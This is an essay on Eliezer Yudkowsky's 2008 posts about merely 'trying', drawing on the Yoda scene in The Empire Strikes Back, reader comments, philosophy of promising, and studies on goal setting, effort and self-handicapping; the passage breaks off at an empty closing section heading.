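# Yudkowsky's "Trying to Try" and "Use the Try Harder, Luke": the critique of merely trying

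## The two posts and the Star Wars scene they discuss

"Trying to Try" and "Use the Try Harder, Luke" are two short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence theorist. He posted them on the blog Overcoming Bias on 1 and 2 October 2008. Both start from a line in the 1980 film *The Empire Strikes Back*, in which the Jedi master Yoda tells his pupil Luke Skywalker that "there is no try". Yudkowsky claims that people who set out to "try" for a result often end up aiming only to have made an attempt, which is easier, and then stop far too soon. He argues for this in *Trying to Try* (2008) and makes the same point humorously in *Use the Try Harder, Luke* (2008). The posts still circulate in the rationalist community, the writers and readers around Overcoming Bias and its successor, LessWrong, who study how to think and act better.

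### Yudkowsky and his blog in October 2008

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about bringing beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. A few dozen people wrote for it, but according to its *About* page most of the posts came from Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong early in 2009. A reader who blogged as nameandnature (2008) recommended Overcoming Bias to friends in October 2008 and quoted its statement of purpose, which ends with the words "trying is better than not trying". This conflicts less with Yudkowsky's critique than it seems to, because the stated alternative to trying is doing nothing, while Yudkowsky was writing about people who have already decided to do something.

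Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he used the term for a benevolent AI and described the design features he thought were needed to produce one. Researchers now mostly call the problem of building such an AI "AI alignment".

Yudkowsky wrote about effort partly because he had spent much of September 2008 going over his own mistakes in public. The archive at GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists "My Childhood Death Spiral" on 15 September, "My Best and Worst Mistake" the next day and "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" on the 19th. The nameandnature blogger, otherwise a fan, found some of these tedious. "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", posted on 30 September, the day before "Trying to Try", recalls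 the moment in late 2002 when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw how wrong he had been.

A few days later, on 6 October, Yudkowsky admitted in "On Doing the Impossible" that he had at first not considered Friendly AI at all because it was "obviously impossible". Later he came to see it as merely extremely difficult and took it on, which increased his workload. So he had once done what he mocks Luke for doing, and had used the word "impossible" as an excuse not to start. Readers connected "Trying to Try" with his work straight away. One commenter suggested that, instead of saying he would "try", he could say he was going to figure out whether building Friendly AI was possible and, if it was, build it.

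The two posts now open *Challenging the Difficult* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a series that Yudkowsky describes as being about what it takes to solve a truly difficult problem, including demands that go beyond having accurate beliefs. They are followed by "On Doing the Impossible", "Make an Extraordinary Effort", "Shut up and do the impossible!" and a closing piece. An older wiki list with the same title, edited by Yudkowsky, PeerInfinity and colleagues, places them after ten other posts on topics including humility, lotteries and the wish to become stronger.

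### The scene in the film

Luke is on the swamp planet Dagobah to learn from Yoda how to use the Force, the energy that lets a Jedi move objects with the mind. In the script on IMSDb, an online screenplay collection, the episode begins with Luke standing on his hands. Yoda is perched on his feet, and Luke is stacking rocks by concentration alone. His droid interrupts with frantic beeping. Luke's spaceship, an X-wing fighter, has sunk until only the tip of its nose shows above the water.

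Luke says they will never get the ship out now. Yoda, irritated, complains that Luke is always certain that things cannot be done. Luke protests that this is totally different from moving stones, and Yoda answers that it is different only in Luke's mind. "All right, I'll give it a try," says Luke. "No! Try not. Do. Or do not. There is no try," Yoda replies. Luke shuts his eyes and concentrates. The nose of the ship begins to rise, hovers for a moment and slides back under. Panting, Luke says that he can't do it because the ship is too big. Yoda tells him that size does not matter and lectures him on the Force, and Luke replies, "You want the impossible." On screen he then walks off, though the script has no direction for it. Yoda turns to the swamp, raises an arm and brings the whole fighter to shore. When Luke says he doesn't believe it, Yoda answers, "That is why you fail."

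The wording of the famous exchange is reliable. *Teaching with Star Wars*, a set of classroom lessons on the official Star Wars site for the film's fortieth anniversary, quotes both halves of it, and only the punctuation differs.

### What Yoda's line means

In the film, Luke fails because he does not believe he can succeed, as Yoda tells him at the end of the scene. A commenter, Caledonian, defended this reading under "Trying to Try", arguing that size makes no difference to the Force, so Luke's disbelief was the only obstacle. In the Overcoming Bias thread under the second post, another comment similarly explained why Luke lifted the ship only partway, comparing him to a person who crosses a tightrope without trouble until he looks down. On this account, seeing the ship rise drew Luke's attention back to his belief that it could not.

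This reading fits the scene better than any other, but it is hard to apply outside the film. Caledonian had added that for a Jedi there is only success and not permitting yourself to succeed, and another commenter, pdf23ds, wondered how that works when two Jedi fight to the death. A later reader made the more basic point that the Force responds to people's states of mind as well as to their actions, and that our world does not work that way.

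Other commenters read the line as Eastern philosophy. Jef Allbright told Yudkowsky that he had missed the point, which was that no self exists apart from the thing that acts, so thinking in terms of "trying" is incoherent and a waste of attention. Ian C. took Yoda literally, arguing that without human concepts there are only things that act or don't act. The scene partly supports this kind of reading, since Yoda's lecture is about an energy that runs between him, Luke, the tree and the rock, and between the land and the ship. A commenter also recalled that Star Wars creator George Lucas had described himself to *Time* magazine as a "Buddhist Methodist". But Yoda's own explanation of Luke's failure concerns belief and doesn't mention the self. Allbright also granted that on his reading the line isn't about the chance of success, which means his reading cannot explain why the ship sank.

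Yudkowsky had once dismissed Yoda's line as "Deep Wisdom that is actually quite stupid", because nobody can win just by choosing hard enough and no plan is certain to work. By *Trying to Try* he had changed his mind. He now argued that saying "try" changes the goal from succeeding to making an attempt. Someone who says he will give it a try has promised only an attempt, and a single one, however short, keeps the promise. The lesson on the Star Wars site makes a similar point when it describes Luke as "giving himself permission to fail". In *There is no try*, Nate Soares (So8res), a later rationalist writer who built on Yudkowsky's idea, conceded that Yoda probably meant something else.

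Soares is surely right about that. The script has Luke panting heavily after the lift, so it isn't obvious that he was only going through the motions. He also gives up early, but disbelief explains that as well as a switched goal does. Yudkowsky's reading is therefore weak as film criticism. It is interesting because it raises the question of whether real people switch goals in this way, which no film scene could settle.

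### The invented outtake

Yudkowsky first saw the Star Wars films when he was about seven and remembered Luke as a cool Jedi, but when he watched them again years later, he found a whiny teenager. He seems to have looked the scene up on YouTube on the day he published "Trying to Try", and the clip appalled him. The next day, in "Use the Try Harder, Luke", he presented what he called a "little-known outtake", in which Mark Hamill, who plays Luke, stops to dispute the script with Lucas. He placed a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy above it: "When there's a will to fail, obstacles can be found."

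Yudkowsky invented the exchange between Lucas and the actor. He introduces Lucas as "the director and writer", but Shmoop's *Star Wars Episode V* page credits Irvin Kershner as the film's director. At least one reader believed the exchange was real. A commenter called "retired urologist" asked why the blog's readers treated science fiction authors as authorities. When another commenter, Aleksei, asked whether he had taken the conversation for a real one, he replied, "My gullibility is showing," and added that it was no wonder the actor's position had impressed him.

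Hamill asks how Luke can call raising the ship impossible, and whether he has calculated it and found a mathematical proof. He argues that the ship was already coming out of the swamp, which shows it can be done. Yoda, who has eight hundred years of experience, has also just said it should be possible. The ship is Luke's own, and if he leaves it there, he will spend the rest of his life on Dagobah.

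When none of this moves Lucas, Hamill starts to bargain. He suggests that the film cut to "one month later", with Luke still at the swamp making his thousandth attempt to lift the X-wing. After Lucas refuses, Hamill proposes showing a sunset and a sunrise before Luke declares the task impossible, though he thinks Luke ought to try again when he is rested. Lucas refuses that too. "Five goddamned minutes!" says Hamill, and Lucas answers that he will not halt the story while the X-wing bobs about like a bathtub toy.

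The argument for trying again fits standard decision theory, in which another attempt is worth making when the chance of success multiplied by its value exceeds the value of the time and effort required. Luke has already partly lifted the ship and Yoda says it can be done, which are both reasons to estimate a higher chance. Success is also more valuable because Luke could be stranded without it. The haggling reduces the time required from a month to a day to five minutes, which makes Luke's refusal harder to defend and the scene funnier.

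Hamill also objects to Luke's character, because a skill as rare as the Force must demand something that most people will not give. If "a pathetic loser like this" could learn it, he says, the whole galaxy would have taken it up, and teenagers would train as Jedi because it was easier than high school.

### Should Luke have trusted Yoda?

The best objection came from a commenter who noticed that the joke depends on Luke believing Yoda when he says that the lift is possible. Suppose Luke had waded in and tried to lift the ship with his arms and back. He might have raised the buoyant, air-filled cockpit end a little, but he would soon have concluded that he couldn't lift the rest and was about to injure his back. If the galaxy's best weightlifter, who was also its best coach, then insisted that it could be done, Luke could reasonably think "that's very easy for you to say" and decline to try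 again until he had trained a good deal more.

This weakens two of Hamill's reasons. A champion's word is excellent evidence of what champions can lift, but weaker evidence of what a beginner can. The partial lift also proves less than Hamill supposes. In Yudkowsky's version, the X-wing itself starts to rise, but in the script only the nose comes up, and moving one end of a heavy object is much easier than lifting the whole thing.

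The comparison is weaker than it looks in other respects, though. Luke's sense of what is too heavy comes from a lifetime of using his muscles, and Yoda's point is that this experience is a bad guide here. A good coach also knows something about what his pupil can do, and Luke had been moving rocks by thought a minute earlier. Above all, Luke can't injure his back by trying again with the Force. Even if he thinks there is only a one in fifty chance that Yoda is right about him, a possible way off the planet is worth five more minutes beside a swamp. The objection is a good answer to the thousand attempts, and it may excuse Luke for stopping that afternoon, but it does not justify calling the task "impossible".

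In a comment on "Trying to Try", Stuart Armstrong wrote the reply he thought Luke should have given Yoda: he would try the Force, then a lever, then a crane, and if all of those failed, he would look for another way off the planet. Another commenter, Ken, objected that Luke would then have recovered his ship without learning anything about the Force. Whether leaving the ship in the swamp counts as giving up depends on whether Luke's goal was to get off the planet or to learn the Force.

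One reader found Luke believable, saying that he had been training hard for weeks, his friends were in great danger, and he snapped. Exhaustion is a fair explanation, although Hamill's suggestion of a rest would address it. The reader is mistaken about the friends, because in the script Luke doesn't have his vision of them in pain until a later scene.

Hamill's last warning is that the audience will get up and leave. Lucas assures him that they will sit there and notice nothing odd, because people would not try for five minutes before giving up even if the fate of humanity were at stake. Lucas is right about the audience, but their reaction is weak evidence for his claim about humanity. As another commenter observed, viewers forgive a lot in a film for the sake of pace. A StarWars.com writer, in *From a Certain Point of View*, puts the entire scene at "a mere three minutes or so", so Hamill's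 five minutes of straining would have lasted longer than the rest of the scene. Luke also has no reason to think that the galaxy depends on this particular lift. Yudkowsky, who was thinking about Friendly AI, made the jump from a sunken spaceship to the fate of humanity himself.

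## How setting out to try replaces the goal

"Trying to Try" starts by distinguishing talk about snow from talk about the word "snow", which writers put in quotation marks. Yudkowsky adds that people have to enter a similar "quotation mode" to talk about their own beliefs, and that otherwise they just talk about the world. He uses this to separate a goal in the world, such as a flipped switch, from a goal that concerns only one's own plans for the switch.

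### From flipping the switch to having a plan

According to Yudkowsky, someone who says "I'm going to flip that switch" means that she will work out a plan that should end with the switch flipped, and then carry it out. She isn't claiming to be certain, since any plan can fail, but her goal is still to flip the switch, not to reach a "97.2% probability of flipping the switch". She will count herself as having succeeded only if the switch has moved.

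Yudkowsky grants that in ordinary speech, "I'm going to try to flip that switch" means nearly the same as "I'm going to flip that switch", with a hint that the speaker might fail. But if the plain sentence already describes trying, then adding "try" means she is trying to try. Her goal has become "having a plan that might flip the switch", which she can achieve without flipping the switch.

The new goal is easier to meet, since far more people can try to build a successful startup than can build one. It is also easier to believe you have met it. A founder whose company has gone bankrupt will struggle to believe that it succeeded, but she decides for herself whether she did her best. Yudkowsky describes how she can convince herself that she did. She can treat the first plan she thinks of as the best one, and if she has doubts, she can invent a worse plan to compare it with. She can also count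 whatever resources she is willing to use as everything she had available.

Yudkowsky's example is a person who wants to try to make a million dollars and has one dollar left after buying lunch. She buys a lottery ticket. The ticket might win and she has spent all her available money, so she has tried her best. Yudkowsky asks, tongue in cheek, whether intelligence isn't just getting the best odds from the available resources. The argument depends on the word "available", which here excludes the money she had already spent on lunch.

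Yudkowsky draws the same contrast with a passage from Steven Brust's fantasy novel *The Paths of the Dead*, in which one character advises another to ask what needs to be done instead of what one could do. Someone who asks what she can do starts from the resources she has and ends up with an effort she can defend, whereas someone who asks what needs to be done starts from the result and works back to what it requires, which may be far more than she has.

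*Trying without fail* (Holguín and Lederman 2024) argues that trying to try to do something just is trying to do it. Suppose someone asks whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind. "No, but I tried to try" would be a very odd answer, because it is hard to say what a failed attempt at an attempt would look like. If this is right, the second "try" doesn't lower the standard by itself. Yudkowsky lowers it by describing the plain goal as a plan with "the highest probability you can manage" and the second-layer goal as a plan that "might" work. A person could add the second layer and keep the word "highest", and she would still be looking for the plan most likely to flip the switch.

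Yudkowsky considers a self-modifying AI, a program that can rewrite its own workings. If its goal changed from flipping a switch to having a good plan for flipping it, he writes, the AI ought to end up in a "reflective equilibrium", planning its own planning. It would still judge a plan by how likely the plan was to get the switch flipped, so it would lose nothing by the change. Humans do lose something, because they find it much easier to be satisfied with a plan than with success, and the requirement that the plan be the best available "gets lost along the way".

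### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are three plans for winning a prize. A plan's net value is its chance of success times the value of the prize, minus the plan's cost. All figures are made up.

| Plan | Chance of success | Cost | Net value if winning is worth 100 | Net value if winning is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 40% | 5 | 35 | 3 |
| C | 70% | 25 | 45 | −11 |

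When winning is worth 100, someone who wants to win picks C. An ideal agent told to maximise the chance of winning also picks C, because it has the best odds. When winning is worth only 20, C costs more than the prize is worth, and B is best. Both would then pick B, provided that "maximise" means getting the best chance that is worth its cost.

Someone who wants to have tried stops at A in both cases, because A is the lowest-effort plan that might work and her goal gives her no reason to look further. A is the right choice only when the prize is worth between 10 and about 13. Below that, no plan justifies the effort, and above it, B is better. So one sign of trying to try is that the effort doesn't increase when the stakes do.

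She can also tell herself that she is maximising. If she sets her limit at 1, A is the best plan within it. If she wants more proof, she can think up a plan D that also takes 1 but works 5% of the time, and note that A is twice as good.

All three plans are attempts, which affects how to read the advice to win instead of trying. Yudkowsky's old complaint about Yoda's line, that nobody can win just by choosing to, still holds. Decision theorists have a similar worry about what should count as an option. On one view that Holguín and Lederman discuss, an option must be something a person can't try and fail to do, which rules out winning but allows trying. On that view, people only ever choose between attempts, and the advice to win can only be about how to rank them.

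An agent who faithfully follows the instruction "win" will choose the same plan as one who faithfully follows "maximise your chance of winning". If "win" is better advice for humans, it must be because people judge their own efforts too generously when they are told to maximise their chances. That is a psychological claim, so it can't be settled by arithmetic, but psychologists have run experiments on do-your-best goals, which tell people to do as well as they can without giving them a target.

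### Is it honest to say "I will"?

Nick Tarleton, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, objected to dropping the word "try". He wrote that saying "I will do X" when he can't rationally expect to succeed "feels like dishonest overconfidence", and that if he then fails, he will have told a lie. Another commenter, Dagon, thought the whole post confused "going to" as a prediction with "going to" as a statement of intent. Tarleton replied that his own comment was basically a complaint about this double meaning.

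Separating the two meanings resolves most of the worry, because announcing a decision isn't making a forecast. It is less obvious that a person can sincerely decide to do something despite good evidence that she won't. Marušić (2013) argues in *Promising against the Evidence* that she can. He says that when an action is up to us, whether it is rational to believe we will do it depends partly on our reasons for doing it, so it can sometimes be rational to believe this against the evidence.

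Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, illustrate the idea with a marathon that allocates places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running. You can't treat these chances the same way, because you can decide to run but can't decide to win the lottery. They think "I'll do it … unless I don't" is the wrong response to uncertainty about whether you'll run. An injured ankle would be a reason to stay at home, but merely wanting to skip the race isn't, so your decision shouldn't depend on what you want that morning. You should still take the difficulty into account, for instance by joining a training group.

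This is a good defence of "I will" for training and persistence, but it covers only part of what Yudkowsky has in mind. Making a million dollars also depends on customers, competitors and luck, which the speaker doesn't control. For goals like that, "I will" is honest only if the listener understands that success depends on them too.

A promise to try can tell the listener something they need to know. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) reply to Marušić with the case of a friend whose car often won't start. It would be irresponsible for him to promise to meet you at the station at five, but if he promises to try, you know to have another way home in mind. Someone who promises only to try may still be fully committed. In another of their cases, an Olympic luger whose daughter begs her to promise a gold medal answers that she can only promise to try, though she fully intends to use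 all her willpower. *The Promising Puzzle* also finds it morally problematic to promise against the evidence, but adds that our evidence often supports success, even where many people have failed.

D'Cruz and Kalef defend promises to try, but they concede that such promises have a "fudge factor". It is very hard to know whether one has tried one's utmost, so a person who fails can too easily say that she did. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint. Paavo Ojala, another commenter, ran into this problem when he told his girlfriend that he would try to be a better listener. She called his bluff, and he protested that he wouldn't promise more than he could deliver.

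"I'll try" is often the right thing to say to someone who may need to make other arrangements, but that doesn't make trying the right goal to set oneself. D'Cruz and Kalef make a similar distinction by holding promises to a stricter standard of evidence than private decisions.

### When a small effort is enough

Stuart Armstrong objected that people should try when resources are scarce or giving up is a reasonable option. When he was younger, he tried to be a historian and a mathematician, and only mathematics worked out. He could have given up sleep to pursue history, but he thought this "would have been dumb".

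Armstrong is right, because when the prize is worth 20, anyone who insists on plan C loses 11 on average. Asking only what needs to be done can lead to the same mistake. An anonymous commenter pointed out that a person who refuses to consider what she can do will end up gambling, possibly with her health. Yudkowsky's closing line, "Don't try your best. Win, or fail," makes no exception for such cases. But elsewhere in the post he describes someone who wants the result "above all else", and Armstrong didn't want to be a historian that much.

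Another reader said he was happy just to try to understand Yudkowsky's posts, since understanding all of them might get him fired. DanielLC answered that this wasn't trying one's best at all: "You're just trying the optimal amount." The reply is good because the reader knew how much the posts were worth to him and didn't pretend to have done his best. That is different from deciding only after failing that the goal never mattered much, an excuse that is harder to use if you decide in advance how much effort to make.

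Alan Crowe, writing as a mechanical engineer, defended attempts he expects to fail. He will try a plan even when he thinks a particular problem will stop it, because he wants to see what happens. A second rocket may blow up like the first, but this time he will be recording the telemetry. The invented numbers can show what such an attempt is worth. Suppose winning is worth 100, and running a test subtracts 1 from the net value but reveals whether plan C will work. The test can't win anything, but someone who runs it first will spend resources on C only in the 70% of cases where C succeeds, which raises the net value from 45 to 51.5.

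Yudkowsky's argument doesn't count against such attempts, because they succeed if the person learns something, and she can check whether she has. Crowe distinguished this sense of "try" from a second one, the psychological mechanism that lets people fail through faint-heartedness again and again without understanding why. He worried that Yudkowsky's attack on the second sense would hide the first, and he applied this to Yudkowsky's refusal to start writing code for a general AI. Richard Hollerith replied that urging people to write such code was "highly irresponsible", because he thought tinkering with general AI designs was the most likely cause of human extinction. Learning from a failure requires surviving it, so Crowe's method suits uncrewed rockets better than projects where a single failure could be fatal.

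### Is it pretending?

Years later, an anonymous commenter took offence at the suggestion that "I am going to try" might mean anything less than actually trying. To the commenter, the phrase signals extra effort because failure is a risk. The commenter argued that even thinking about a problem for a few minutes and then dropping it counts as trying, because for those minutes one is looking for a way to win. The commenter called what Yudkowsky describes "pretending to try".

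Some philosophers' accounts of the word "try" would support this. According to Ludwig's *Let me go and try* (2021), saying that someone tried to do a thing means that she did something with the intention of doing that thing. On this account, a person who intends only to have made an attempt would not be trying at all.

Holguín and Lederman disagree, and their cases fit Yudkowsky's better. In one, you push as hard as you can against a wall to show a company's shareholders that nobody can topple it. You don't want the wall to fall, but the demonstration would be a fraud if you only pretended to try. In another, you play chess against a much stronger friend who will be equally devastated if he loses or if he notices that you aren't trying your hardest. Your best option is to try your hardest and hope to lose. In both cases, your reason to try has nothing to do with wanting to succeed.

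The person with the lottery ticket isn't pretending either, since her ticket could win. But the chess player has to play properly to convince a friend who is good at spotting sham attempts, whereas she only has to convince herself. Whether what she does counts as "trying" depends mostly on how the word is defined.

The anonymous commenter asked a better question, which was why anyone would want to feel that they had tried and failed, since failure is painful. This commenter avoided unwelcome tasks by deciding that they were too hard to be worth starting. A week after the first post, Yudkowsky answered that a person who sets out only to try can't be sure of succeeding but has "a surety of having tried", and he thinks this certainty is a relief.

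### Why calling for more effort doesn't help

The obvious remedy for stopping too early is to demand more effort, and in *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, posted on 7 October 2008, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds. The first is a desperate effort, made as if one's life were at stake, which is how he translates the Japanese word *isshokenmei*. It helps with some tasks, since anyone who can summon their willpower for thirty seconds can lift more than usual, but it isn't enough to lift a truck. That takes an extraordinary effort, which means doing something outside one's training and routine. He ranks this higher but also considers it more dangerous, because someone with a bad creative idea could blow up the truck and the bystanders, whereas a desperate lifter may tear a muscle.

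One reader of that post reported that Japanese schools drill *isshokenmei* into children from nursery school on, and that a parent who says it before an exam means little more than "Try your best." This undercuts Yudkowsky's admiration for the word but supports his larger argument, because it shows that even a phrase for fighting for one's life can come to mean only "make an effort."

*Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, posted the next day, turns the argument on Yudkowsky's own advice. He imagines someone who reports that she left her comfort zone and brainstormed for five minutes, but that none of her wacky ideas were good enough. She has succeeded at making an extraordinary effort without solving the problem. The same goes for the five minutes that the actor begged for in the invented outtake. Yudkowsky says that people who call Friendly AI impossible could dutifully work on it for five minutes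 by the clock, and would come up with nothing if they intended only to have tried. Because a person can supply whatever kind of effort is asked for and then stop, he ends by demanding only the result.

By "impossible", Yudkowsky means that no way of doing the thing is in sight, and he excludes cases where someone has proved it can't be done. This restriction matters for the defence of "I will" because Marušić says, in the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, that difficult things can be up to us but impossible ones can't. His argument therefore doesn't support resolving to do what is strictly impossible.

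Yudkowsky wants someone facing a problem that looks impossible to intend to win without expecting either success or failure. If she talked herself into expecting success, he writes, she would probably lose, perhaps after little effort, because she trusted the universe to be fair. She also needs to keep in mind all the reasons the problem looks impossible, or she will seize on a solution that doesn't work. But if she is convinced she will fail, she will search for a while, find nothing and say, "Oh well."

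Rioux, in *Hope*, describes an ordinary case of this, though it may sound like a contradiction. Betsy has a bad record with exercise but has decided to run a marathon. She rates her chances as low, and she believes neither that she will succeed nor that she will fail. She hopes to succeed, and by keeping her attention on that possibility she finds new methods, such as a running partner and an expensive coach. Rioux distinguishes this from deciding merely to try, meaning to take only some of the necessary steps. If Betsy had decided merely to try, it wouldn't be irrational for her to also make plans that would stop her from running. Because she has decided to run, she can't reasonably sign up for a bicycle race on the same day. Rioux argues, much as Yudkowsky does, that believing in success can do harm, since people who are sure of themselves tend to skip burdensome precautions against temptation.

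Yudkowsky has more trouble with the question of when to stop. He says he can't put a probability on anyone's building a Friendly AI, and that refusing to use probabilities might even be justified for problems of this kind. But without a probability one can't work out how much an attempt is worth, and aiming to "win" sets no limit on what to sacrifice. He does reserve the advice for "very special occasions", and he warns that losing hurts and wastes time and sees nothing heroic in working harder than the problem requires. Rioux has a more practical suggestion. While Betsy trains for this year's marathon, she can save money for next year's in case she fails, as long as she can still afford the coach.

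## What experiments show about aiming at effort and giving up early

Neither post cites an experiment. Yudkowsky argued from a film scene, a lottery ticket and his own sense of how people behave, but some of his claims can be tested. If he is right, people who aim only to make an effort should achieve less than people who aim for a result. People should also treat effort as a merit in itself, because otherwise having tried would be little comfort. And they should give up while continuing would still be worthwhile. Psychologists have studied all three predictions, but none of the experiments below shows anyone replacing the goal of succeeding with the goal of having tried.

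### Doing your best or hitting a target

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham built a theory of goal setting on experiments that typically give two groups the same task and the same amount of time. The experimenter tells one group to do their best and gives the other a specific target that is hard to reach. The group with the target usually produces more. Heslin, Carson and Vandewalle (2008) report in *Practical Applications of Goal Setting Theory to Performance Management* that hundreds of laboratory and field studies show this benefit. In their 2002 summary, Locke and Latham gave pooled effects of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a target does better than about 66% to 79% of the people told to do their best.

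Locke and Latham concluded that people who are asked to do their best don't do it. The instruction includes no external standard, so each person sets her own, and a wide range of results can satisfy her. Someone who needs twelve ideas knows at seven that she hasn't finished, but with a do-your-best goal she can stop there and feel that she has done what was asked. Doing your best literally means maximising, so the shortfall is good evidence that people judge their own efforts too generously, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

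The experiments don't match Yudkowsky's case exactly, because a do-your-best goal is still a goal to produce something, and an experimenter sets it, whereas Yudkowsky's person changes her goal herself. The targets they compare it with are also both specific and hard. Locke and Latham have pointed out that specific goals don't necessarily raise performance, because they vary in difficulty. Buying one lottery ticket, for example, is a specific goal but an easy one. A clear success condition therefore isn't enough to help unless it is also demanding. The research also doesn't support "Win, or fail" as a way of keeping score, because people who miss a hard target may still have done more than they would have without it.

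Research on exercise is less favourable to targets. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for Exercise and Sports Science Australia, cites a meta-analysis in which specific goals raised people's activity no more than vague ones such as "be more active". Swann and colleagues have studied open goals, such as "see how far you can walk in 6 minutes", which invite people to explore what they can do. *Easy or difficult*, an article on changing eating and exercise habits, reports that open goals made certain groups more interested in repeating the activity than SMART (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) goals did. Open goals seem most promising for people who aren't yet active.

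Someone whose goal is to see how far they can walk cannot fail, and Yudkowsky distrusts goals that are safe in this way. But for an inactive person, walking again next week matters most, and missing a target on the first day might put her off. Wanting to walk again is a weaker result than actually doing it, and exercise, unlike flipping a switch, has no definite finishing point. Still, these studies count against any general rule that setting a vague goal is a way of giving up.

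Hard targets can also be a poor choice when someone is learning. *Goal setting for thriving and sustainable success in the performing arts* notes that specific, challenging goals beat do-your-best goals only under certain circumstances, and treats new skills and difficult tasks as a problem for the rule. In one of the studies it describes, SMART goals did no more than pre-performance routines to raise musicians' confidence in their own abilities. Heslin and colleagues likewise say that the results of goal setting depend on task complexity, commitment and feedback. This is a problem for Yudkowsky because the evidence for hard targets is weakest in cases like his two main ones. Luke was learning a new skill, and Friendly AI was a hard problem that nobody knew how to approach.

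### "I'll try" in the counselling room

Unlike participants in goal-setting experiments, clients in counselling choose their own words. Amrhein and colleagues (2003) looked for a link between those words and what clients later did in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that aims to strengthen a person's own motivation to change. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language and Subsequent* Cannabis Use, a later trial, describes the coding system. Coders sort statements into desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness and commitment. "I want to cut back on using marijuana" expresses desire, while "I swear I will never use marijuana" expresses commitment. Coders also score each statement's strength from −5 to +5. Amrhein and colleagues found that clients' language helped predict who would change, which fits the suspicion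 that weak wording goes with weak commitment.

Commitment language has not predicted outcomes in every study. The review *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes how Baer and colleagues analysed 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs and weren't seeking treatment. They found no association between commitment language and outcomes. Talking about reasons for change went with a larger drop in days of substance use a month later. Statements about not wanting to change, or not being able to, were rare, at about one every eight minutes, but they strongly predicted less abstinence after one and three months. In that group, the statements that predicted worse outcomes were closer to Luke's "I can't" than to his "I'll give it a try".

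Neither finding isolates the effect of the word "try". If clients who say "I'll try" do worse than those who say "I will", the reason may be that they face a harder struggle and know it. In that case, teaching them to say "I will" would not improve their results.

### Credit for effort that produces nothing extra

People give credit for effort, which makes having tried a more attractive goal. *The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,502 participants, covering paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising. Participants judged effort morally admirable, and in most of the studies they also rewarded it with money, even when it produced nothing extra.

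One of the studies describes two factory workers, Justin and Mark. Both make about six widgets an hour, 96% of them flawless, and both work as fast as they can, but the work is easy for Justin and hard for Mark. Participants rated Mark's character higher than Justin's, by 0.42 standard deviations on traits such as honesty and 0.76 on traits such as dedication.

Tissot and Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle*, repeated this study in 2024 with 682 people in Germany and Mexico. Mark again scored higher than Justin on honesty and dedication, but by less. On the honesty scale he averaged 5.23 out of 7 to Justin's 4.95, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations, and on the dedication scale the difference was only 0.23. Mark no longer got extra pay, since German participants thought the two men deserved about the same wage and Mexican participants gave Justin slightly more. In both countries people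 rated Justin as clearly more competent. So people seem to give modest moral credit for effort, but they don't reliably pay more for it.

*The road to heaven is paved with effort* (Bigman and Tamir, 2016) found that effort affected moral judgement whatever the outcome, so someone who works hard to return a lost wallet gets credit even if the owner never gets it back. Observers seem to read effort as a sign of how much the goal matters to the person. That is a sensible way to judge a stranger, and Celniker and colleagues argue that it helps people choose whom to cooperate with. It also gives people a reason to display effort. According to Rolfsen's *Why humans respect hard work regardless of results*, Azim Shariff, one of Celniker's co-authors, uses this to explain the colleague who makes a big show of working hard without getting great results.

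Tissot and Roth describe a finding by Berry and Lucas (2022) that moral credit levels off once effort exceeds what society expects, as when someone who found a wallet returns to the spot three days in a row. This fits Yudkowsky's argument particularly well, because a person who mainly wants credit has good reason to do a respectable amount of work and stop there, even if the goal requires much more.

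But these studies ask people to judge somebody else, usually a stranger in a short story. *See me, judge me, pay me*, a project that extends the research to care work, points out that until recently the stranger was always male. The person Yudkowsky describes has to satisfy herself that she has tried. *Effort Provision in a Game of Luck* is closer to her situation because it concerns people's own work. Standard economic theory predicts that nobody will exert effort when it can't affect the result, but people do so in a game of pure luck, and the article proposes a moral explanation. If that explanation is right, people value their own effort as well as other people's, but it wouldn't follow that they stop trying too early when the result matters.

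### Arranging an excuse in advance

Mark's hard work made him look good but less able than Justin. Someone who cares more about seeming able might prefer to fail for a reason unrelated to ability. Psychologists call it self-handicapping when people act, or choose the conditions of a performance, so that they have an outside excuse if they fail but still get credit if they succeed.

Berglas and Jones (1978), in *Drug choice as a self-handicapping strategy in response to noncontingent success*, gave college students either solvable or unsolvable problems. In the first of two experiments, they told all the students that they had done well, including those whose problems had no solution. Before a retest on similar problems, each student chose between a drug that supposedly improved performance and one that supposedly impaired it. Men who had been told they did well on unsolvable problems preferred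 the drug that supposedly impaired performance. Women didn't show this pattern. Men showed the same preference in the second experiment.

These men gave up some of their chance of success to make failure less painful, and they did it before they had failed at anything. That is good support for the McCarthy remark at the top of "Use the Try Harder, Luke", about obstacles turning up when there is a will to fail. It is weaker support for "Trying to Try", because the excuse is almost the reverse. A person who has tried to try says she did her best and it wasn't enough, while a self-handicapper makes sure that nobody, perhaps including himself, ever sees his best. He also gives up the credit that observers would have given him for hard work. Both make failure acceptable ahead of time, but the experiment shows only that some people will accept a lower chance of success to do so.

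### Stopping while more work would pay

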